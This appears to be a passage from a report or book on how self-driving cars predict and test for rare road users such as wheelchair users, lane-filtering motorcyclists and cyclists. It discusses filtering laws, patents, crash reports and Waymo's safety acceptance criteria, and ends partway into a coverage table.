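Suppose the car from the earlier examples, which travels at 13 m/s and needs 27.6 m to stop, is 40 m from the point where Adam might enter its path. If it keeps its speed, it has just under one second to watch him before it must decide whether to stop. If it immediately starts slowing to 8 m/s, braking gently at 2 m/s², it can watch him for about 2.7 seconds, because it needs only 12 m to stop from the lower speed. If he turns out to be moving away, the car speeds up again and has lost about one second.

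Considering several possible paths works only if the dangerous one is among them. In Tempe, Uber's software could generate several paths for each object, but none of its recorded forecasts showed Herzberg walking into the car's lane until the last moment. A planner that ignores paths with a probability below 1% would also miss a 0.1% chance that Adam is travelling backwards. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1% would keep that path, but the car might then slow for every wheelchair user near a road and for many other unlikely events.

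A predictor can also be confidently wrong, in which case nothing triggers the car to slow down. Treviranus described this in the retest with the backward wheelchair. Developers can partly guard against it by using warning signs that do not depend on the predictor's confidence. In Tempe, the system had already changed its classification of Herzberg three times by 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 m away. If these changes had triggered braking at 4 m/s² after half a second, the car would have stopped in about 58 m.

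Such a trigger would also cause false alarms, since the system may also switch back and forth in how it classifies a bush or a parked trailer. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous for the traffic behind at higher speeds, which is a reason to start by slowing gently while there is still room to do so.

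Another safeguard is to predict an extra path for every road user, whatever their class, that continues at their present speed and in their present direction. That path would have put Herzberg in front of the car and Adam in the road. This method requires the car to keep tracking the person through changes of class, and it does not allow for sudden turns. It also does not help with a wheelchair user waiting to set off or a child hidden by a queue of cars. In those cases the car has to slow down because of the location, before there is any movement to predict.

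## Motorcyclists between lanes and cyclists: from road rules to driving decisions

A motorcyclist riding between two lanes of slow cars is often easy to predict, because they usually keep following the line between the lanes. The cars are the greater danger, because any car that changes lanes can close the gap before the rider can brake. The Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles' *Motorcycle Lane Filtering Study* (2021) cites a 2015 report from the University of California, Berkeley, which lists lane changes by other vehicles among the main risks of filtering.

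A driving system therefore needs rules about when the car may move sideways, as well as a good forecast of what the rider will do. Those rules depend partly on whether the law allows the rider to be there.

### What the law allows

In New South Wales, Australia, motorcyclists may filter past stopped or slow vehicles if they stay below 30 km/h, according to the NSW Government's *Lane filtering*. They need a full licence and may not filter in school zones or beside the kerb or parked vehicles. Riding between vehicles at more than 30 km/h is a separate offence that carries a heavy fine and three demerit points.

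California is more permissive. A 2016 law lets motorcyclists pass between rows of stopped or moving vehicles and sets no speed limit for doing so, although it authorised the highway patrol to write safety guidelines. When the Virginia study came out in December 2021, Virginia treated the same manoeuvre as reckless driving. A bill to legalise a limited form of it had failed the year before.

The table also includes two American states with stricter limits than California's. The last column shows how far behind a car a lawful rider could be when the car starts to change lanes and still reach the car before the lane change ends. It assumes that traffic is stopped and that a lane change takes 4 s.

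| Place | Traffic that riders may pass | Rider's top speed | Distance covered in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Stopped or below 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 33 m |
| Montana | Stopped or up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | 20 mph (32 km/h) | 36 m |
| Utah | Stopped, where the limit is 45 mph or less | 15 mph (24 km/h) | 27 m |
| California | Stopped or moving | None set | No fixed distance |
| Virginia | None | Not applicable | No lawful riders |

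The table gives American rules as of 2021, and states keep changing them. Minnesota passed a law in 2024 allowing motorcyclists to ride between lanes, which about a dozen states still prohibited at the time, according to Land Line's *States approve motorcycle lane-filtering rules*.

Legislators disagree partly because the evidence on safety is mixed. In a 2014 study of California motorcyclists who had crashed, the Berkeley researchers found that those riding between lanes were less likely to have been hit from behind. The 2015 report found fewer head injuries and deaths among them. But a French project described by the Washington Traffic Safety Commission found that riders were about four times as likely to be injured in a crash while sharing lanes. Both findings could be true, because riders between lanes could crash more often but less severely.

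When developers move a self-driving car from San Francisco to Sydney, they have to change its predictions so that it expects slower motorcyclists between lanes, and none there in school zones. They also have to check their terms, because "lane splitting" refers to a lawful practice in California but an offence in New South Wales. A requirement to "make room for lawful lane splitting" copied from California would apply to nobody in New South Wales.

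Where filtering is legal, the car's duties change too. The New South Wales government tells motorists not to move deliberately into the path of a rider who is filtering legally. It also advises riders not to filter around buses and heavy vehicles, so a driverless truck in Sydney should have fewer riders filtering beside it than a robotaxi does.

### Riders who filter illegally

Suppose a developer in Sydney programs a car to check for riders up to 33 m behind before it changes lanes in stopped traffic. A rider doing 50 km/h covers 56 m in the 4 s the lane change takes. If this rider is 45 m back when the car starts to move over, the rider reaches the car after 3.2 s, when it is already most of the way across. The rider is breaking the law, but checking farther back would have prevented the crash.

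In Virginia, the same approach would give a check of zero metres. Some people will filter there anyway, including visitors from states that allow it. Oregon's governor, Kate Brown, vetoed a filtering bill in 2021 partly because she doubted that all riders would obey its speed limits. Whether or not that doubt justifies a ban, it is sensible for developers to expect some riders to break such rules. IEEE 2846 also does not require behaviour to be lawful to count as reasonably foreseeable.

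To protect these riders, the car only has to look further back and sometimes wait a few seconds before changing lanes. A check of about 60 m would cover the speeding rider in Sydney and also a rider in California doing 80 km/h past traffic moving at 30 km/h, because the difference in speed between rider and traffic is the same. Developers can already test for riders going much faster than the law allows. In Foretellix's ready-made simulation scenario *Motorcycle splitting lanes*, they can set the motorcycle's speed anywhere from 0 to 150 km/h.

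The law matters more when a car is deciding whether to help the rider past. A car in California might move to one side of its lane to widen the gap. In Virginia, this might encourage riding between lanes, which the state has banned. A car there could reasonably stay in the middle of its lane, as long as it still checked for riders before leaving it.

### The split zone

TuSimple, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has published a design that puts most of these decisions into a few explicit steps. The design appears in a group of patent applications that share the title *Systems and Methods for Operating an Autonomous Vehicle* (2023). One application covers the motorcycle method. Another, by Foster, Li and colleagues (2023), mainly claims a way to steer trailers around stopped vehicles, but also describes the motorcycle method in detail.

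The vehicle first detects a motorcycle with cameras, radar or lidar, ideally from at least 100 m away. Sensors that measure speed can get misleading readings from the wheels, because the top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the motorcycle's speed while the bottom is momentarily still. The software filters out these readings and then tracks the motorcycle from one reading to the next.

Next, the software compares the motorcycle's position with a "split zone", a strip that runs along the line between two lanes and extends partly into each. The motorcycle counts as lane splitting if it is inside the strip. The strip can vary with the width and curve of the road, and the software can widen it in rain. The software can also place a strip between the outermost lane and the shoulder.

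The software then sets what Foster and colleagues call a lane permission parameter for each of the two lanes. Each parameter either permits or forbids the vehicle to enter that lane. The setting can depend on whether local law permits lane splitting and whether the motorcycle has two wheels or three, since three-wheelers are wider and fit less easily between lanes.

Finally, the planner chooses a path that the permissions allow. If the vehicle may stay in its lane, it can shift away from the rider. If it may not be in either lane next to the rider, it moves to another lane before the motorcycle gets close. Other rules require it to avoid blocking a rider who is trying to pass, and to overtake a lane-splitting rider only from at least one lane over.

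This is a useful example of a written specification for a small group. It names the behaviour, defines it by something sensors can measure and connects it to a specific restriction on the vehicle. An engineer can test each step separately.

However, this definition depends heavily on the distance chosen. Foster and colleagues suggest counting a motorcycle as straddling lanes if its centre is within 2, 3, 4 or 5 feet of the line. In a lane 3.6 m wide, a threshold of 5 feet (1.5 m) on each side leaves only a 0.6 m strip for normal riding. Many riders who are following traffic keep to one side of the lane, and the software would treat them as lane splitting. A threshold of 2 feet widens the normal strip to 2.4 m, but the software could then miss a lane-splitting rider who swings wide around a car's mirror.

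A motorcycle's position at a single moment also doesn't show whether the rider is filtering or changing lanes. The software could wait to see whether the motorcycle stays near the line, but a rider going 10 m/s faster than the traffic gets 10 m closer every second. For lane changes, it seems safer to block the car's move immediately and lift the restriction if the rider moves away.

The response to illegal lane splitting is more doubtful. Where the law prohibits it, the vehicle may move to the lane furthest from the rider to avoid what Foster and colleagues call "illegal and unpredictable activity". This is reasonable on an open highway when the rider is far away. But in a traffic jam it could require several lane changes, each across another line where someone may be riding. Riders are also no less predictable where lane splitting is illegal, and holding a steady position would usually be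 safer for both the rider and the vehicle.

TuSimple never had to settle these questions on a large scale. It has since renamed itself CreateAI and turned to video games and anime, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Autonomous driving truck startup TuSimple rebrands as CreateAI*. The application shows that engineers worked out the problem in some detail, but it contains no test results. A related patent, which Justia's *Patents Assigned to TUSIMPLE* lists as granted in February 2025, describes a vehicle that draws one boundary around a group of motorcycles and stays outside it to avoid merging into the middle of a convoy.

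### Earlier work at Ford and Waymo

Ford had already proposed a system in which the motorcycle itself detects that it is lane splitting (Nelson, 2018). A forward-facing camera checks whether the lane line stays near the centre of the picture for long enough to rule out an ordinary lane change. If it does, the motorcycle sends a radio message to nearby vehicles, for example those within 50 m.

*Facilitating lane-splitting by motorcycles*, a patent granted in 2020, describes vehicles that check whether they can help a motorcyclist ride between lanes. A vehicle that can help flashes lights on the side facing the rider, and a row of vehicles can flash in sequence to mark a clear path. These vehicles delay lane changes that would only save time and, where there is space, move away from the rider's path. A vehicle that must change lanes to reach its destination warns the rider, perhaps by making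 the handlebars vibrate.

Motorcycles and cars could exchange messages about their intended movements, which no camera can guarantee to detect. But this would protect only riders whose motorcycles have the equipment, and only around vehicles that can receive the messages, so someone on a 20-year-old motorcycle would get no benefit. Messaging would be a reasonable addition to detection by the car, but a poor substitute for it.

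A second Ford application, published in May 2018, put the detection in the car. As *Ford is Developing a Lane-Splitting Detection System* explains, the software compares successive images of the space between lanes in simplified shades of grey. An approaching rider appears as a growing cluster of changing pixels, and the car can then delay a lane change until the rider has passed. The method detects movement in a particular place without first having to recognise a motorcycle, so in principle it would also work for a bicycle or a scooter.

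In *Keeping motorcyclists safe* (2016), a software engineer named Christian, who rides a motorcycle and worked at Waymo when it was still Google's self-driving car project, explained that the team had taught its software to recognise lane splitting and respond to it. The cars had observed it many times in California, which helped them predict how a rider would move around them. When it was safe, they moved slightly aside to give the rider more room. Christian gave no figures for how often the cars noticed a rider in time, but his account shows that at least one developer had both recordings of the behaviour and a motorcyclist on the team before driverless taxis reached the public.

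### The Nilsson collision

In December 2017 a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt and a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, collided in heavy traffic in San Francisco. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had a person in the driver's seat. Nilsson injured his neck and shoulder, and needed lengthy treatment and time off work, according to the BBC's *GM settles self-driving legal action with California biker* (2018).

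Nilsson and GM agreed that the car had started to change lanes to the left and then come back, but they disagreed about where he was. According to his lawsuit, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Motorcyclist Sues GM for Self-Driving Car Collision* (2018), he was behind the car in the same lane. He carried on when the car moved left, and it "suddenly veered" back and knocked him down. According to GM, as reported in Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018), he had just ridden between two vehicles in the centre and right lanes. He then moved into the centre lane, brushed the side of the car, wobbled and fell.

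GM also said that San Francisco police, in their report, blamed Nilsson for merging into the car's lane before it was safe. The accident report at California's motor vehicle department also put him at fault, for trying to overtake on the right when conditions did not permit it. Nilsson sued in January 2018, and Carrier Management (2018) reported that GM had agreed to settle by early June. The terms are secret and GM admitted no fault, so the settlement doesn't show which account was right.

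For a specification, the events both sides agreed on matter more than the dispute over fault. A car that abandons a lane change moves sideways a second time, back into the space it has just left. A rider 10 m behind and travelling 4 m/s faster than the car would draw level in 2.5 s, so a space that was empty when the car pulled out may be occupied when it returns.

A developer could easily overlook this, because the obvious check before moving left is on the left, and in both accounts Nilsson was behind the car or to its right. Software that treats the original lane as a safe fallback would not check for him at all. A rule like TuSimple's would help only if the planner checked again whether the return path was permitted. If neither lane was clear, a car in slow traffic could stop briefly across the line, which is awkward but gives everyone time to see it.

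### Riders passing stopped robotaxis

Robotaxis now stop in traffic thousands of times a day, and motorcyclists and cyclists keep moving when cars stop. One evening in December 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing to let passengers out, according to a Waymo report in the records of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). A motorcyclist was passing on the right, between the car and a row of parked vehicles, when a passenger opened the rear right door and the motorcycle hit it. Waymo reported damage to both vehicles and no injuries.

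The software did not open the door, but it determined where the car stopped, and it left a gap beside the kerb wide enough for a motorcycle and about as wide as an open car door. New South Wales forbids filtering beside parked vehicles, so a rider there would have been breaking the law, but the passenger would still have needed a warning.

Other reports to NHTSA from the same period involve different kinds of riders. In each, the Waymo car was driving itself slowly or had stopped.

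| Report | Place | Rider | What the Waymo car was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, December 2025 | Palo Alto | Cyclist, taken to hospital with minor injuries | Stopping during a right turn to give way to a cyclist |
| NHTSA, May 2026 | San Francisco | Cyclist on an electric bicycle | Slowing to drop off a passenger, right signal on |
| NHTSA, May 2026 | San Francisco | Motorcyclist | Stopped during a right turn to give way to a pedestrian |
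| NHTSA, May 2026 | Los Angeles | Cyclist | Slowing beside a stopped SUV because of a fight in the road |
| NHTSA, June 2026 | San Francisco | Scooter rider in the same lane | Slowing for a red light |

These cases cannot show how often such crashes happen or who caused them. Waymo wrote the reports, and a report is not a finding of fault by NHTSA. A report can also cover a crash in which the Waymo car played almost no part. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo car, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

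The reports are more useful as a list of situations to plan for. Slowing down usually makes a car safer, and a system that measures its caution by its speed would score well in all five. But a car that slows for a pedestrian or a passenger also changes how much room people coming from behind have, and they may not be able to see why it slowed. Signalling early and braking gently would give them more time to react.

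Motorcyclists' organisations want both the right to filter and vehicles that can cope with it. In *Lane Splitting*, the American Motorcyclist Association endorses riding between lanes at safe speeds and offers to help groups trying to legalise it. In Virginia, the association and the Virginia Coalition of Motorcyclists were the only groups to take a formal position in favour. The state had invited insurers, police forces and truckers to the discussion, but no developers of automated vehicles.

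Riders also have reasons to doubt the technology. A RideApart article on motorcyclists and self-driving cars noted that Uber's software failed for several seconds to identify Elaine Herzberg. It also cited tests by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, in which adaptive cruise control (which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead) had difficulty detecting motorcycles away from the centre of the lane. The motorcycling journalist Mark Gardiner wrote for Cycle Gear that developers must have plenty of data on how their cars deal with motorcycles but are usually unwilling to share it. Waymo's 2016 statement addresses the worry about recognition but not the request for data. Developers could publish how often their cars detect a filtering rider in time at various closing speeds, which would meet that request without revealing their software.

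### Cyclists who balance, take the lane or pass a queue

Cyclists use some of the same gaps as motorcyclists, but they are slower and have habits of their own. In 2015 a cyclist in Austin, Texas, wrote online about meeting one of Google's test cars at a junction with stop signs on all sides. The car had arrived first, so he waited for it in a track stand, balancing without putting a foot down while the bicycle rocked slightly backwards and forwards. He said the car started to cross but stopped each time he rocked forwards, and this went on for about two minutes.

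Nobody was in danger, but the case shows that the safeguard of predicting that everyone will continue at their present speed gives false alarms for a balancing cyclist. A bicycle that rocks forward 5 cm in 0.2 s is moving at 0.25 m/s, and a 4 s forecast at that speed puts it a metre into the junction.

One remedy is for the software to measure how far the cyclist has moved overall and ignore shifts of less than 30 cm, so that a rocking bicycle never triggers it. A cyclist who sets off, accelerating at 1 m/s², crosses that threshold in about 0.8 s, and the car would have to leave enough room for this short delay. Google's engineers could also have collected examples of track stands, which are common among some urban cyclists and easy to stage.

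Taking the full lane means riding near the middle of it, so that drivers cannot squeeze past. Cyclists do this where the lane is too narrow to share, and many places permit it. In a lane 3.2 m wide, a 2 m wide car and a 0.7 m wide cyclist leave only 0.5 m of free space in total. A car passing within the lane would come dangerously close even if the cyclist kept to the very edge.

A predictor trained mostly on cyclists who keep to the side may forecast that a cyclist in the middle of the lane is about to move over. The car may then move up close behind and wait for an opening that never comes, which to the cyclist looks like a driver pushing them out of the way. The simplest requirement is to treat a cyclist in the middle of a lane as occupying all of it, follow at a normal distance and overtake only by changing lanes. This can delay the car, which takes 40 s to cover 200 m behind a cyclist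 riding at 5 m/s, compared with 15 s at 13 m/s. A developer who rewards smooth progress should check that its software does not learn to recover those 25 seconds by following too closely.

Cyclists passing a queue often ride between the cars and the kerb, where turning vehicles can hit them. Suppose a car at the front of a queue takes 3 s to turn right across their path. A cyclist at 6 m/s covers 18 m in that time, so the car has to check at least that far back along the kerb before it starts to turn, even if nothing beside it moved while it waited. TuSimple's strip between the outermost lane and the shoulder would be a natural place to check. Both Ford's patent and TuSimple's application mention that bicycles can also ride between lanes.

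The law may treat two riders in the same gap differently. New South Wales, for example, bars motorcyclists but not cyclists from filtering beside the kerb. A self-driving car may need to distinguish between the two to predict their speed, but it should check the gap for anyone before it turns.

### Doors and bicycle lanes

A cyclist passing a stopped car also has to watch for opening doors. A human driver might warn a passenger that a bike is coming, but in a robotaxi the software has to give that warning. The car is well equipped to do so because its sensors already cover the road behind. If a passenger needs about 4 s to open the door and step clear, the car should warn of any cyclist within 24 m who is approaching at 6 m/s. For an electric bicycle at 9 m/s the distance is 36 m, so a system designed around the speed of ordinary bicycles would warn too late.

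The warning should be both sounded and shown on a screen, because a deaf passenger may miss a chime and a blind passenger will miss a message. The car could also hold the door shut for the few seconds until the rider has passed. This is more reliable than a warning, which passengers can ignore, but they must be able to override the lock in an emergency. Neither measure helps if the car has stopped where riders arrive one after another, because passengers will soon lose patience.

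Where the car stops therefore matters most, and the interests of two small groups, cyclists and disabled passengers, can conflict. Some disabled passengers need to get out right beside the kerb. A wheelchair user may need the kerb for a ramp, and someone who is blind or walks with difficulty may not be able to cross a bicycle lane safely. If the bicycle lane runs along the kerb, the car can reach the kerb only by blocking the lane.

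Cyclists then have to ride around the stopped car. Suppose a cyclist spends 20 m in the traffic lane at 5 m/s, which takes 4 s. A car travelling at 13 m/s covers 52 m in that time, so any car less than 32 m behind when the cyclist pulls out will catch up before the cyclist is back in the bicycle lane, unless it slows down. If 300 cyclists an hour use the street, a one-minute stop affects about five of them, and a five-minute stop to load a wheelchair affects about 25.

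Stopping in the traffic lane instead keeps the bicycle lane open, but the passenger then steps out into the path of cyclists. The motorcyclist in San Francisco hit a door in much the same position, while riding between the car and the kerb. A third option is to drive on to a loading bay or a side street. For most passengers this means a short walk, but for someone who can walk only 50 m it may make the trip pointless.

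Both groups are behaving legitimately, since cyclists have a legal right to the lane and some passengers need the kerb. But they need the same space only on some trips, because most passengers can walk from a side street. A developer could make side-street stops the default and let passengers who need the kerb request it in the app without explaining why. The car would then block the bicycle lane only for those passengers, and only where there was no accessible bay nearby.

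This would not remove the conflict, because the longest stops would still be for wheelchair users and people in a hurry might make false requests. Cities could do more than developers by building loading bays that a ramp can reach without crossing the cyclists' path. Until they do, a specification that only requires the car to stop "as close as possible to the destination" favours the passenger and puts cyclists at risk.

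## Testing for rare behaviour before release

A developer that has written rules for wheelchair users or for motorcyclists who ride between lanes of traffic must still test whether its software follows those rules. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a short sequence of events, such as a scooter rider swerving out of a crosswalk into the car's path, and run the software through many versions of it. They take scenarios from crash records, test-vehicle recordings and lists drawn up by experts. In simulation, they can vary speeds, distances and whatever blocks the car's view. On a closed track, they can stage fewer encounters but use real sensors, with mannequins where a person could get hurt.

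Developers also need to define what counts as passing a test. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two options from an international standard. A developer can set a maximum rate for some dangerous event, or require the car to prevent any crash that a competent and careful human driver would prevent. Both options can protect small groups, but only if the test scenarios include those groups.

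### Who is missing from the scenarios

Crash records are a natural place to start because they show how people get hurt. *Use case definitions and initial safety-critical scenarios*, from the European research project SAFE-UP, describes existing crashes and groups the people outside cars as pedestrians, cyclists and riders of powered two-wheelers. Holländer, Colley and colleagues (2021) note in *A Taxonomy of Vulnerable Road Users for HCI* that road safety statistics use much the same categories.

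People who avoid dangerous roads rarely appear in crash records. Suppose 1,000 people on foot cross at each of a city's 500 busiest junctions every day, and each has a one in 10 million chance of being hit per crossing. Drivers would hit about 18 of them a year. Wheelchair users face ten times that risk, so most take another route, and only one a week crosses at each junction. Drivers would hit a wheelchair user about once in 38 years. A scenario library based on ten years of crashes would contain about 180 people on foot and probably no wheelchair users, although their crossings are the most dangerous. If the city then rebuilds the kerbs and wheelchair users return, self-driving cars will meet people who were not included in the tests.

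Published lists of scenarios have gaps too. *A systematic review of safety-critical scenarios* (Deshmukh, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 47 scenarios from 39 papers. Some are quite specific, such as a cyclist who stands up on the pedals to accelerate and a pedestrian who stands in the road indefinitely. But the search terms included "skateboard" and "E-scooter" and nothing for wheelchairs or motorcycles, and neither appears in the scenario tables.

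### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo's tests cover conflicts that somebody else starts, for example by running a red light. Kusano and colleagues compare the car with a simulated driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. This driver's response time is

response time = a + b × r

where r is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and a and b come from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The simulated driver tries braking alone and swerving to either side, and the test keeps the best outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, this driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when someone else had started the conflict.

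Waymo uses a smaller value of a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the car has to match a simulated driver who reacts faster. Kusano and colleagues do not give the real values, but if the difference were 0.2 s, the simulated driver would react 2.6 m sooner at 13 m/s. They justify the stricter benchmark on the grounds that these collisions can be severe and the cars often drive on dense city streets.

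To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the simulated driver, in each group of similar scenarios and for each of the two classes of road user. For most people outside vehicles, a collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10%. For child pedestrians the threshold is 1.5%, because Waymo's injury estimates did not account for age and a car is more likely to strike a child with its lower front. A developer can set a separate threshold for one group when it has a reason to. Wheelchair users are also low to the ground, but the 10% threshold would apply to them.

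Waymo also has a method for finding new scenarios. When it prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it kept the scenarios that apply anywhere and searched its recordings for differences between the areas. People on scooters and skateboards, who look like pedestrians but move much faster, were eight to nine times as common in the new areas. Riders passing within 3 m at more than 5 m/s were 17 times as common. The existing scenarios included riders who used the road like vehicles or crosswalks like pedestrians. They did not adequately cover riders who started in a crosswalk and suddenly left it, or who rode the wrong way, so Waymo added scenarios for them.

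In this case, the developer noticed scooter riders, who look and move unusually, because they were common enough to stand out in a count. People like Adam would be too rare to be noticed this way.

Waymo builds most scenarios by recording an encounter on a closed track, then changing the positions or speeds in simulation to make a collision more likely, so the people on the track never have to come dangerously close. Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with soft mannequins, to check that the simulation does not understate collisions. The software passed the evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix, which had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Of these scenarios, 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

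A car can pass the test and still fail a small group of people. The 35 groups of scenarios average about 370 scenarios each. If ten scenarios in one group involved wheelchair users, and the car hit all ten users while the simulated driver hit none, the car could offset those collisions by avoiding ten others that the simulated driver did not.

When choosing test scenarios, Waymo does not add ones in which the simulated driver easily avoids a collision, because Kusano and colleagues expect the car to avoid it too. Waymo uses other methods to look for unexpected failures in easy situations. An attentive driver can easily avoid a wheelchair user crossing slowly in plain view, but software that misreads wheelchairs would do worse than a human here. Elaine Herzberg's death was a failure of this kind, since an attentive operator would have had time to respond.

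Testing every possible appearance of every road user would take hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo instead relies on separate perception tests to show that the car responds equally well to different versions of the same object. That is reasonable for coats of different colours, but a wheelchair also changes how a person moves, and a perception test cannot show that the car will predict that movement correctly.

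Adam would be a difficult case for the benchmark because the simulated driver responds only once the surprising event begins. If testers decide that the event begins when Adam enters the road, rather than when he starts rolling backwards towards it, a car that reacts late will look as good as an attentive human driver.

A car that stops or changes lanes to avoid one person may get in the way of another. Kusano and colleagues leave the risk of these later collisions out of the tests, which is a bigger gap for motorcyclists. A car could pass by swerving around a pedestrian into the path of a motorcyclist riding between lanes. The paper also defines vulnerable road users as pedestrians and cyclists, so it is unclear whether the stricter benchmark applied to conflicts with motorcyclists.

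### The twelve acceptance criteria

Collision avoidance testing is one of twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out all twelve in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. In Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company described this as the first time any developer of autonomous vehicles had published so much detail about its safety processes. Several criteria deal with other matters, such as cybersecurity and cars that block traffic. These four bear most directly on people outside the vehicle:

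| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | How it divides the results |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and injuries compared with a benchmark driver | By scenario group, with either vehicles or vulnerable road users |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles compared with human drivers | By severity, with a check on specific types of interaction |
| Vulnerable road user interactions | Behaviour close to vulnerable road users | Overall, with analyses of clusters of events |
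| High severity assessment | Foreseeable scenarios that could cause severe injury | By type of conflict |

None of the twelve criteria requires separate results for wheelchair users, people with canes or motorcyclists who filter between lanes. The criterion on vulnerable road users comes closest. It covers pedestrians (presumably including wheelchair users), cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. If reviewers had recorded enough encounters with wheelchair users, they could analyse them as a cluster.

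Waymo's high severity assessment could help, because the company tracks how often its engineers discover new dangerous scenarios. But it prioritises known scenarios by frequency, so a rare combination of person and movement may get little attention even if the injury would be severe.

Written requirements are a more direct way to get rare behaviour tested. Under the criterion for verification and validation, engineers attach a measurable check to each requirement, and reviewers assess the risk of any requirement that has not passed. If Waymo wrote a requirement about powered wheelchairs moving at 3 m/s, someone would have to test it or account for the risk of leaving it untested.

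Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, and no criterion takes formal priority. Senior staff weigh the results together and can respond to doubts by limiting where the cars drive and how many miles they cover. They can therefore act on a bad result for wheelchair users, but the criteria do not ensure that they will see such a result.

### Standards and consumer tests

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. A typical case is a car that misjudges a wheelchair user even though all its sensors work. Developers following the standard are expected to cover known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

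*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition of an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and of a validation target as the value used to argue that the car meets that criterion. A developer could apply both to a small group, such as wheelchair users, though neither definition requires this. The criterion might be that the car is at least as safe around wheelchair users as an attentive driver, and the target might be no more collisions than that driver would have in 500 wheelchair scenarios.

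Waymo has searched its own road tests for hazards missing from its scenario library. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a test driver had taken over and someone else had started the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%), so Waymo added new scenarios. Of the uncovered collisions, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. The review improved the library, but this kind of review mostly finds fairly common hazards. If one conflict in 10,000 involved a wheelchair user travelling backwards, a sample of 419 would have only a 4% chance of including one. The rate of new discoveries could fall almost to zero while the library still lacked that case.

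Developers following UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the third edition, from 2023, as the most recent. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that each clause sets a requirement and adds "prompt elements" to help developers avoid overlooking anything important. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that highly automated vehicles need this kind of standard because ISO 21448 is not sufficient for them.

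Philip Koopman, an engineer who led much of the work on UL 4600, has said that developers must address interactions with bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, according to ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. The standard's lists of prompts are deliberately incomplete, and ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) says design teams should add whatever is relevant to their vehicle and the places where it will drive. A team in San Francisco should therefore consider riders filtering between lanes of traffic. But the prompts only list subjects to consider, and the developer still decides what to test and what counts as a pass.

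Outsiders may never learn what the developer decided. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says developers do not have to publish any technical information from their safety case. The assessment report states how far they meet the standard but does not include their safety argument, so a disability organisation could not use the report to check whether anyone had tested how the car responds to a wheelchair.

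Consumer crash-test programmes publish their methods, but they mainly test driver assistance in ordinary cars. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, tests whether a car brakes automatically for people outside it. Its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) justifies the pedestrian tests by how often cars hit pedestrians, and describes the typical crash as one where a pedestrian crosses the path of a car travelling at city speed. Choosing tests by frequency is a sensible way to prevent the most injuries, but it gives testers no reason to include people who rarely appear in crash records.

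According to Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, who work for a test track, carmakers, insurers and a traffic-sensor company, Euro NCAP planned to make its tests more varied from 2026. They used traffic data to identify obstructions and road features to add to existing test scenarios, which makes the setting more realistic but doesn't necessarily add new kinds of people. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that follows the Euro NCAP protocols. Their paper, *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users*, lists pedestrians, cyclists, electric scooter riders and motorcyclists as the people at risk. None of these accounts mentions a wheelchair user or a motorcyclist riding between lanes, so a good rating is not evidence that a car can handle either.

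### The "race to the edge"

Treviranus proposed a test designed for unusual people. In 2017 the Inclusive Design Research Centre challenged machine learning developers to a "race to the edge". Universities and colleges would write secret tests of unusual situations and requests, and the results would be public. Treviranus reported that the most popular developers were interested, and expected the race to begin that October.

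The tests did not yet exist by late September. *Invitation for the Race to the Edge* (Pereyra, 2017) invited teams to a one-day event on 10 October to write them. Each team would ideally include someone who had been excluded because they were different and someone with a very basic knowledge of machine learning. Teams would produce an "edge scenario" and criteria for success, and could win a prize donated by an AI company. The invitation covered AI in general, from job applications to medical diagnosis, and listed being run over by automated vehicles as one of eight risks. The host was BIG IDeA, a programme run with the Ontario government to help businesses become more accessible, according to Ontario's Universities' *Building an Inclusive and Accessible Future*.

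No tests or results appear to have been published, and it is unclear whether any developer took part. The idea is still good, because secret tests prevent developers from training on the answers, and a person who has been misunderstood may think of cases that an engineer would not. For cars, the main obstacle is that outsiders cannot run a company's driving software. A regulator could require developers to run the scenarios themselves in front of an independent witness and report the results. The organisers would then have to write new scenarios regularly, because developers would learn the old ones.

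### A coverage table

Developers can find gaps in their tests with a coverage table, which lists the combinations of road user, movement and setting to test. With five kinds of each, the table has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells. The percentages below are invented shares of 100,000 recorded encounters.

| Road user | Movement | Setting |
|---|---|---|
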